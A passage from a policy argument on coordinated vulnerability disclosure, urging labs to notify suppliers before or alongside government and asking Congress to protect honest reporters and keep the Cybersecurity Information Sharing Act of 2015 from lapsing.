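Until such a body has a track record, a lab that finds a flaw in a supplier's product should tell the supplier first, or at the same time as any government. An agency gains much less from keeping a flaw secret if the supplier is already fixing it. The lab can tell the government which component and versions are affected and what the flaw allowed, and explain how to exploit it only to the supplier. Lawmakers could help by barring agencies from penalizing a lab solely on the basis of a prompt, honest report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already limits how regulators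 may use threat information that companies share with the government, which is another reason for Congress not to let it lapse.
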